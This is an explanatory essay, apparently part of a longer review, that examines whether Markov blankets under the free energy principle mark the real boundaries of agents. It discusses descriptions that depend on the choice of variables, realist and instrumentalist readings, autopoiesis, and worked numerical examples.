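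The amount of data matters in a similar way. Bruineberg and colleagues note that scientists usually choose a network by weighing how well it fits the data against how complicated it is. One standard score, the Bayesian information criterion, charges half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each extra parameter. Suppose the inside and the outside still correlate at 0.1 in the data once we know the blanket. A direct link between them then improves the fit by about 0.005 nats per observation:

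| Observations | Improvement in fit | Charge for the link | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 | no link, so there is a blanket |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.5 | a link, so there is no blanket |

The same organism therefore has a blanket in a small study and lacks one in a larger study. Friston and colleagues removed nearly 60% of the connections in their brain data because the data did not justify them, and some of those connections may have been real but undetectable without more data. Collecting more data corrects this mistake, as it does with noise.

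Two descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail can give different blankets without either being mistaken. In a row of ten cells that each affect only their immediate neighbours, the blanket of cell 1 is cell 2. If we record only the odd-numbered cells, its blanket is cell 3. With cells one millimetre apart, the boundary has moved from one millimetre away to two. More data would not overturn either result, because cell 2 screens off cell 1 from all the other cells, and cell 3 screens it off from the other recorded cells, 5, 7 and 9.

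A change of variables can also destroy a blanket without losing any information. Raja, Baggs and colleagues (2022), in *The emperor has no blanket!*, imagine an animal that must decide whether it can fit through a gap between two obstacles. We could describe its surroundings by the position of each obstacle or by the width of the gap. The size of the gap relative to its own body matters most to the animal, and this is a relation between inside and outside. Raja and colleagues argue that such relations cross any division between internal and external states.

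We can see the effect by replacing the external variable in the Gaussian example with the difference between the external and internal variables. The new description contains the same information, because the internal variable and the difference together determine the external variable. But given the blanket variable, the internal variable and the difference have a correlation of about −0.71, whereas the internal and external variables had a correlation of zero. A defender can correctly object that the difference was never an external state, because it includes the internal variable, but we have to know which variables are purely external before we can look for the blanket.

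### Relative, arbitrary or unreal

Critics and defenders draw different conclusions from this dependence. A blanket might be relative to a description, meaning we have to state the variables and level of detail before asking where it is. It might be arbitrary, meaning no choice of description is better than any other. Or it might be unreal, meaning it corresponds to nothing in the system.

The examples support the claim that blankets are relative, but not that they are arbitrary, because some descriptions are plainly worse than others. A noisy reading is worse than a clean one, and a network that connects a hammer directly to the spinal cord leaves out things we know about. In his commentary, Friston similarly accepts that no blanket is privileged but denies that this makes the choice between them arbitrary.

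Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, add that a scientist's explanatory interests guide the choice. Someone who wants to explain how a cell maintains itself has a reason to look at the membrane rather than a random slice through the cell. They point out that all models simplify, and that a simplified model can still represent its target approximately. An astronomer has reason to treat the Earth as a point when calculating its orbit and as a sphere when predicting the shape of its shadow on the Moon, and the Earth is real in both cases.

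Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, finds the same situation throughout physics. Physicists have to decide what belongs to a system and what to its environment before they can calculate anything, and they revise the decision if the results are bad. It would be unfair to expect researchers to identify blankets without the kind of assumption that every other science uses.

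These replies answer the charge of arbitrariness, but they leave open where the good assumptions come from. Colling (2022), in *Return of the math*, gives an example from research on rhythm. The same equations describe two people's swinging legs falling into step and two pendulum clocks synchronising, but they do not predict which clocks will synchronise. Clocks side by side on one wall may do so because the wall carries vibrations between them, while clocks on opposite walls do not. We learn this by studying the wall. Similarly, if a biologist places a cell's blanket at the membrane because the membrane restricts what can pass, the biologist has used knowledge about membranes to determine where the boundary is. The blanket can then help to check whether anything gets around that boundary.

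The claim that blankets are unreal goes beyond the evidence. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that we have no reason to doubt that a pattern of independence exists just because a system has many such patterns and our interests lead us to pick one. The row of cells supports their argument, since whether cell 3 screens off cell 1 from cell 5 has a definite answer that doesn't depend on our interests. But this defence applies equally to all 35 of the row's enclosing blankets, so it shows that the patterns are real but not that any of them is the boundary of an agent.

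In *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories*, Beck (2022) argues that the warning against confusing a map with the territory is true but irrelevant, because we only ever have models. But having only models doesn't make the warning irrelevant, since some findings hold up under many different models and others depend on one. For example, a microscopist and a chemist who use unrelated methods can agree about where a cell's membrane is. If blankets found with different variables and levels of detail also agreed, we would have much better reason to trust them.

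### The Markov blanket trick

Raja and colleagues had already made a stronger accusation in 2021, in *The Markov blanket trick*. They argue that a modeller can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then describe the system as making inferences. In their view, the description fits only because the modeller arranged the variables to make it fit.

Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When it runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. In 2020, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed that one can describe an engine with a governor as performing active inference. Others have applied Markov blankets to the Earth's climate and to networks of enzyme-catalysed reactions. If we can describe all these systems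 in such terms, then we learn little about whether something is an agent by describing it that way.

With enough freedom in choosing variables, we can construct a blanket between any inside and outside, however they are related, by recording the internal state twice and calling the second record the blanket. Anyone who knows the second record already knows the internal state, so learning about the outside adds no information about it. The formula for conditional independence holds, but we have learned nothing about the system.

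The trick requires investigators to choose the variables after seeing the result. Those who fix them in advance can fail to find a blanket, as Pearson did with the outlines of chemical spots. The accusation is therefore serious for people who fit a blanket to a system they already regard as an agent, but it doesn't apply to every use of blankets. Raja and colleagues would probably reply that fixing the variables in advance only moves the important decision earlier. That seems right, although others can then criticise the decision before anyone knows which boundary it will favour.

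Rorot, Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *Enough blanket metaphysics, time for data-driven heuristics*, object that even an honest search for a blanket may be pointless. To find an exact blanket, we need the equations that govern the whole system, and they ask what a blanket could teach us once we have those. It may teach us quite a lot, because people often fail to see what equations imply. Biehl and colleagues wrote down every influence in their four-variable system and still needed a calculation to discover that the blanket doesn't fully separate inside from outside. But Rorot and colleagues are right that we almost never have the equations for a living animal. They recommend approximate methods, which can suggest where to look for a boundary without proving that it is there.

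### Comparing selves across descriptions

If a blanket is relative to a description, so is any size that we calculate from it. A change of description can change which of two agents is larger, so it matters more than a switch from miles to kilometres, which alters every size in proportion.

Two hypothetical organisms lie along different rulers. The interior of the first runs from 4 to 11 millimetres, and that of the second from 6 to 14. Each point along a ruler interacts only with its neighbours, so the nearest recorded points outside an interior form its blanket. We measure the distance from one side of each blanket to the other, first with recordings at every millimetre and then at every fifth millimetre.

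| Organism | Recordings every 1 mm | Recordings every 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| First | from 3 to 12, so 9 mm | from 0 to 15, so 15 mm |
| Second | from 5 to 15, so 10 mm | from 5 to 15, so 10 mm |

The first organism is smaller in the detailed recordings than in the coarse ones. We could sensibly insist on the most detailed recordings available here, because we already know where each interior begins and ends. When we don't know that, more detail can move the boundary inwards without limit, as it did in the spinal cord.

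Leaving out a single variable can have a bigger effect. If a model of the blind person's walk has no variable for the tip of her cane, it cannot place her boundary there, and the boundary may extend no farther along her arm and cane than her palm. The 0.8-metre difference comes from the list of variables, not from anything about her.

Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, says that to get from blankets to real boundaries, we would need reliable rules for recognising which models capture a system's structure, rather than economically summarising some data about it, and which patterns of independence in those models correspond to boundaries. Facchin thinks such rules would be very valuable but doubts that blankets can provide them.

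Until someone finds such rules, anyone who claims that one self is larger than another should state the variables and level of detail used, and give some evidence that the order stays the same when these change. Pezzulo and Levin's broadest comparisons might pass this test. A human body is about 100,000 times as long as a typical human cell, and no reasonable change in measurement spacing would reverse that order. Comparisons between two people, or between one person with and without a tool, are much less secure. Even a stable order would only rank the regions that the blankets enclose, and by that standard the whale still has a larger self than the human.

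## What would make some blankets real boundaries of agents

Literalists, realists and instrumentalists can all accept that the whale's blanket is larger than the human's, but they disagree about what kind of fact this is. Literalists think blankets are part of the world, so a blanket's size is a fact like the length of a bone. Realists think blankets belong to models, but that some represent real boundaries and give their approximate sizes. Instrumentalists think blankets are useful devices, and that a blanket's size is a setting that helps a model work.

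The target article by Bruineberg and colleagues drew 35 commentaries. In their reply, they find that defenders of the free energy principle take positions across this whole range, and that Friston's own publications vary just as widely. They add that realism about science in general doesn't commit a person to realism about blankets, since someone can believe in electrons and cell membranes and still treat blankets as tools. They recommend instrumentalism only to people who are determined to keep using Friston blankets, and think it is also reasonable to drop the construct.

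### If the world consists of blankets

Literalism makes most sense to someone who thinks the world is fundamentally mathematical or informational, as the physicist John Wheeler proposed under the slogan "it from bit". Bruineberg and colleagues read Friston's commentary as leaning toward this view. If reality is a network of dependencies, then a pattern of screening off in that network is as real as anything else, and cells, organisms and groups could literally be blankets within blankets.

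Even if literalism were true, we would still need a way to tell which blankets belong to agents. The Game of Life, a simple computer world, shows why. Each square of a grid is on or off, and fixed rules set its next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Only squares and rules exist in that world, so literalism would be true there. But the ring of squares around any patch carries all the influence between the patch and the rest of the grid, whether the patch holds a glider or is empty, so we could not pick out the glider's blanket from a complete list of blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues use the same game to make a different point, that its rules cause things inside the game, but we can learn about causes in our own world from them only if we have grounds for matching the game to our world.

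In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, Nave (2022) grants for the sake of argument that reality is one big network and finds the same surplus of overlapping blankets. Organisms also replace their parts. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* renews its entire membrane in an estimated 4 to 10 minutes. If its real blanket consists of particular particles, that blanket disperses long before the organism dies, but literalists hold that the organism must preserve its blanket to exist.

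Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, ask how a mathematical object could have the causal powers of a boundary. A literalist can reply that "the membrane" and "the pattern of independence" describe the same thing. But on that view, a vast number of things still have exact sizes, and most of them are not agents.

### Representing a boundary without being one

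Realists can avoid most of these problems. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff call it the "literalist fallacy" to assume that a blanket can represent a real boundary only if the organism literally has a blanket. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2025) argue that mismatches between the theory and real systems are a poor reason for instrumentalism.

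*Response to Karl Friston*, a post on The Brains Blog, illustrates this with Galileo's law of equal heights. A ball that rolls down one slope climbs the next to the height it started from, if the track is perfectly smooth and there is no air. No real ball does this, yet nobody thinks the law is useless or about nothing. The post concludes that the free energy principle likewise holds in an idealised model.

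A physicist can check Galileo's law by polishing the track, because the ball comes closer to its starting height as friction falls. A realist about blankets needs a similar trend, and only some of the theory's idealisations provide one. Around Pearson's chemical spots, the leak shrank to nothing as the boundary grew thicker. In the one-way example, however, the blanket still leaves about half of the correlation no matter how weak the coupling becomes.

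Bruineberg and colleagues accept that a moderate realism is possible. They ask for a stable, non-arbitrary way of matching the model to its target, and say that researchers have applied the formalism only to toy models, where they take the match for granted. That claim leaves out the brain recordings that Friston and colleagues analysed in 2021, although that analysis did not produce a unique partition.

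Perhaps it was a mistake to want a unique boundary. Sprevak (2022), in *What realism about agents requires*, argues that agents nest and overlap, so we have to say what sort of agent we mean before asking where it ends. This doesn't make the answer a matter of taste. A person's average coffee consumption depends on whether we count cups or millilitres and over what period, but once we have decided, the person's drinking fixes the number. An agent's extent could be real in the same way. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to blankets, because converting cups to millilitres never changes who drinks more, whereas changing the level of detail can change which of two organisms has the greater extent.

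Sánchez-Cañizares thinks that a consistent instrumentalist risks denying that systems exist. If they do exist, he argues, each must have something much like a Friston blanket to filter the influences that support or threaten it. His realism allows a blanket to be a real boundary for a limited period and then give way to another, so a measure of an agent's extent would have to specify when it applies. His argument gives good reason to believe that systems have real boundaries, but less reason to believe that these are blankets, because a membrane can filter influences without screening off the interior.

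Structural realists commit themselves to less. Beni (2024), in *Structural Realism About the Free Energy Principle, the Best of Both Worlds*, follows the philosopher John Worrall, who held that scientific progress lies more in the structure of theories than in their content. For example, in the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects while picturing light as a vibration in an ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the equations. Beni looks for similar continuity between the equations of thermodynamics and those of the free energy principle. *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025) also finds a structural realism central to self-evidencing, Hohwy's account of the mind.

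The history of the free energy principle offers a small test of this view. When Friston and colleagues moved from momentary states to paths, the formula for a blanket kept its form, so a structural realist might trust the formula. But a system can satisfy the path version and fail the steady-state one. The change preserved only the form of a separation, which does not specify a spatial extent.

### Blankets as useful devices

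Ramstead places his instrumentalism in a long tradition in the philosophy of physics. He repeats Alex Kiefer's formulation that the best scientific model of an organism is a statistical model of the organism's world. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022, revised 2025) similarly presents the principle as a theory of inferences about inferences, and rejects the charge that people who use the principle mistake their models for the world.

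Pisano, in *An instrumentalist take on the models of the Free-Energy Principle*, defends instrumentalism with a more critical argument. Pisano says these models are meant to be isomorphic to their targets, so that each part and relation in the model matches one in the organism. Pisano thinks such a match is very unlikely, and that without it the models represent nothing. This argument depends on the premise that the models are meant to be isomorphic. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff ask only for approximate representation, such as a street map gives of a town even if it omits an alley.

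Hipólito and van Es (2022) make a more appealing case, pointing out that the right system to study depends on the question. To explain a baseball catch, we study the fielder, the ball and the grass. To explain the fielder's part in the game, we add the other players and the score. To explain a weekly leisure routine, we need the whole week. They see no use for a further fact about the fielder's true boundary, since none of these investigations would depend on it. This is persuasive about the fielder but harder to accept for a bacterium, which dies if its membrane breaks, whatever anyone is studying.

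According to Bruineberg and colleagues, the philosopher Matteo Colombo doubts that instrumentalism about blankets is as successful or as uninteresting as they had suggested, and warns against a version detached from evidence. On this view, instrumentalism is a substantive claim that could be false, because someone has to show that blankets are useful modelling devices. For the blind person with the cane, we could fit two models to recordings of her walks, one with the boundary at her palm and one with it at the cane's tip, and see which better predicts the kerbs she misses. A result of 1.2 metres would mean that the longer boundary predicts better for this task. A model of her balance might predict better with a boundary at 0.4 metres, and the two results would not conflict.

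Useful settings can also depend more on the user than on the object. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* includes a limiting case in which the data carry no information, so the designer's requirements alone determine the type of interface. A size calculated from such a model would reflect those requirements rather than the object's extent.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest that researchers can move by degrees from instrumentalism towards realism. They might begin with a blanket that only helps to predict a cell's behaviour, then add the processes that build the membrane and account for how living systems depart from equilibrium. Each addition commits researchers to more specific causal claims, which gives the model more ways to be wrong. Bruineberg and colleagues like the idea of a spectrum but object to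 placing Pearl blankets at one end and Friston blankets at the other, because researchers can take a realist or an instrumentalist view of either kind.

This is the most workable of the proposals because it replaces a dispute about the nature of blankets with a question about what else we know about a given boundary. It leaves open which additional facts would make something an agent's boundary.

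### Free energy is too easy to minimise

Supporters of the free energy principle might look to free energy itself, and say that a blanket bounds an agent if what lies inside it minimises free energy. Unfortunately, a cup of tea can meet this condition. Let x be the number of degrees by which the tea is warmer than the room, and suppose that it cools at a rate equal to x, with small random fluctuations that give x a variance of one once the tea has settled. The surprise of any temperature is then

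−ln p(x) = x²/2 + a constant,

and its slope is x. So on average

rate of change of x = −x = −(slope of surprise).

The tea's temperature follows the gradient of its surprise downward. Free energy equals surprise when the belief in the formula is exact, so we can say that the tea minimises free energy by seeking the temperature it expects, but this only restates the law of cooling.

The steam engine with Watt's governor is a more interesting case because the governor regulates the engine's speed. The angle of its arms varies with that speed, so an observer could read the speed from the angle and call the angle a belief. In 2020, Rubin, Parr, Da Costa and Friston extended the approach to the Earth's climate and self-organisation on a planetary scale. If minimising free energy were enough to make a blanket the boundary of an agent, the largest self we know of might be a climate system, and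 we could conclude this without identifying any goal it pursues.

Seth and colleagues draw a useful distinction between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its engine because its states correspond to the engine's. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them against its input is better described as having a model, which it might also use to imagine things or to consider what would have happened otherwise. They propose that we have reason to say a system has a model if saying so leads us to predictions we would not otherwise have made. They expect the difference to be a matter of degree.

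### Mere and adaptive active inference

*The Markov blankets of life* draws a related distinction between "mere active inference" and "adaptive active inference". Two pendulum clocks on a shared beam are an example of the first. They fall into step, and each clock's motion comes to carry information about the other's, but the clocks can't do anything to change how they affect each other. In adaptive active inference, a system has a model that extends into the future, which it uses to compare the likely consequences of different actions. It then changes its relation to its surroundings accordingly.

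A lizard that does best at 35 degrees can show the difference. The lizard is at 33 degrees, and a rock at 35 degrees lies across a shaded gully, where the lizard's temperature would fall to 31 for one step. If we use the squared difference from 35 as a stand-in for surprise and ignore anything the lizard might learn on the way, staying gives a surprise of 4 at every step, while crossing gives 16 once and 0 afterwards.

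| Steps considered | Cost of staying | Cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 |

A lizard that only reduces its present surprise never moves, while one that looks at least five steps ahead sets off. If the gully takes two steps to cross, the surprise of crossing rises to 32 and the lizard has to look nine steps ahead. So if it crosses short gullies but not long ones, we can infer that it looks between five and eight steps ahead. This is the kind of new prediction that Seth and colleagues ask for, and it measures how far ahead in time the lizard's goals reach. A blanket could not measure this, because the lizard has the same skin however far ahead it looks.

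Adaptive active inference excludes tea, governors and clocks, but it includes some machines. For example, some heating systems use a weather forecast to warm a building before a cold night. They compare the future consequences of their actions, as the lizard does. If agency means planning, we should count such a system as a modest agent. Many biologists and philosophers of biology would disagree, because somebody else built the system, set its target and repairs it when it breaks.

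### Living things make their own boundaries

Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana used the term "autopoiesis" for an organism's continual production of its own parts and boundary. Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono (2022), in *Who tailors the blanket?*, argue that the free energy principle gets the order wrong, because it requires a system to have a blanket before it can perform active inference, whereas in living things action also produces the boundary. A cell short of food, for example, moves towards a higher concentration of glucose and uses what it finds to maintain its membrane. Suzuki and colleagues say the same of Otto, whose notebook became part of how he remembers only after he had made a habit of carrying and using it. In their view, a blanket at most coincides with the result of such activity.

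Kiefer and Hohwy write that we can tell organisms from their surroundings well enough without the principle. They value it as an account of how systems act to keep their boundaries intact, however we first identify them, which is almost exactly what Suzuki and colleagues find missing. The simulation by Palacios and colleagues partly supports each side, since active inference produced the blanket around the group, but no cell had to make its own blanket.

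Nave's deeper objection, beyond the replacement of particles, is that a network of dependencies can show how a structure constrains a process, but not how the structure depends on that process for its existence. When two coupled pendulums come to rest, the beam between them remains and will constrain them again if someone sets them going. A cell has no such resting state, because its membrane and enzymes channel its chemistry but decay unless that chemistry keeps rebuilding them. Nave concludes that cells are much more like candle flames than like pendulums.

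Beck and Ramstead answer the part of this that concerns turnover. They blame methods with fixed blankets for the "false impression" that waves, flames and living creatures cannot have blankets, and their algorithm follows a flame as it consumes new fuel. But the algorithm does not show whether the flame sustains its own boundary. To find that out, we have to interfere with the inside and see whether the boundary fails. Friston did something close to this in 2013, when he silenced the internal particles of his soup and the arrangement fell apart. That experiment is better evidence of a self-maintaining boundary than the partition he started from.

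Planning and self-production don't always go together:

| System | Returns to its usual states | Looks ahead | Makes what bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of tea | yes | no | no |
| Engine with a governor | yes | no | no |
| Heating system with a forecast | yes | yes | no |
| Candle flame | while the wax lasts | no | partly: it keeps itself hot but makes neither wick nor wax |
| Bacterium | yes | at most a few seconds | yes |

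The heating system plans further ahead than the bacterium, and planning is the better guide to how far a thing's goals extend. But the bacterium has the stronger claim to a boundary of its own because it produces itself, and self-production is more useful than planning for deciding where a thing ends.

### Organisation first, blanket afterwards

In López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going while taking in matter from outside. To be an agent, it must also adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They cite Nave's 2025 book for the claim that free-energy descriptions cannot identify which systems produce their own boundaries. They treat blankets and active inference as "derived modeling tools", so the investigator first finds a self-maintaining organisation and may then describe it with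 a blanket.

A toy cell shows how we could find the organisation first. Its membrane holds its enzymes together, the enzymes make fats, and the fats repair the membrane. The enzymes also need sugar, which none of the three produces. If we group items that depend on each other, directly or through a chain, the membrane, enzymes and fats form one group and sugar is outside it. A given list of dependencies allows only one such grouping, whereas the row of ten cells had 35 blankets and no rule for choosing among them.

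The method settles less clearly which dependencies belong on the list. Suppose a second microbe lives on the cell's waste and gives off the sugar. The loop now runs through both, so they form a single group. This may be correct, since neither survives for long alone, but the same reasoning would group animals with the plants that make their oxygen. López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise that constraints act, decay and return at different speeds, which suggests a way to limit the size of the group. If the membrane fails within minutes without fresh fats, but the cell can live on stored sugar for a day, then the cell is one unit on a scale of minutes and the pair is one unit on a scale of days. An extent measured this way has to be stated with a timescale, which biologists could find by cutting off each supply and watching what fails and when.

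Such a measure hardly needs the blanket, because the positions of the parts that maintain one another give the size, and experiments on those parts show whether we have the right ones. A blanket could still help to reveal an input we had missed, or limit how much the cell can learn at once. In *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, Wiese (2022), who defends the free energy principle, also gives the blanket a small role. He says the principle's philosophical interest lies in the idea that internal states stand for probabilities of external ones, and notes that many theories of mind assume a boundary without deriving it.

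Bruineberg and colleagues go further and argue that active inference doesn't need Friston blankets. At steady state, the information limit leaves an agent no memory beyond what its blanket currently holds, yet many of the best models in the field are about learning and memory. Their builders normally specify an agent's inputs and outputs by hand, and their results don't depend on proving that these form a blanket.

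### A blanket the agent draws for itself

Yon and Corlett (2022), in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, propose a use for blankets that fits none of the three positions. They suggest that people and other animals may have a "cognitive blanket", a model of which events depend on their own actions and which do not. Psychologists can test this hypothesis because it is about what is in an animal's head, and it could be true even if no blanket is an objective boundary.

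An agent that only noticed correlations would often be wrong about what it controls. Suppose a machine hums half the time, and a lamp lights on 90% of occasions with the hum and 10% without it. A woman presses a button on 90% of the occasions when she hears the hum and 10% of the others. The lamp then lights on 82% of the occasions when she presses and 18% of those when she doesn't, although the button isn't connected to anything. If she presses at random instead, the lamp lights half the time whether or not she presses, and she discovers that she has no control over it. This deliberate interference with the usual pattern is the "causal surgery" of the title.

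There is some evidence that people think about control in this way. Yon and Corlett cite a 2017 study by Kulakova, Khalighinejad and Haggard, in which people felt more in control when they believed that they could have acted differently and changed the outcome. In a 2020 study by Wen and colleagues, people seemed to try out exploratory actions when judging what they controlled, but these may have been random variations in behaviour that only looked like experiments. To tell the two apart, Yon and Corlett suggest checking whether people explore more when they are less certain how their actions and the outcomes are connected, because random variation would not change with their uncertainty.

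The same test could work on animals. If an animal explores more when the link between its actions and their results becomes unstable, it may be checking a model of its own influence. Simpler creatures may need only learned associations. A scientist could still describe them well with a Pearl blanket, even though the creatures themselves do not have one in any form.

Yon and Corlett also apply the idea to psychosis. Some patients believe that they control events they cannot affect, and some deny having produced their own movements. Both could result from a cognitive blanket drawn in the wrong place. Apathy might make false beliefs about control harder to correct, because a patient who rarely acts has few chances to discover that they are false. Researchers could investigate this by measuring how often patients test their influence before judging it.

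The proposal measures extent by comparing how far an agent's control reaches with how far the agent thinks it reaches. Suppose a button dims a long row of lamps, each less than the one before, and the change is noticeable as far as lamp 21. After a person has had time to experiment, we ask her which lamps she controls. Her actual reach is 21 lamps, so she overestimates it if she names the first 40 and underestimates it if she names the first five. Neither number measures how many lamps she wants to dim.
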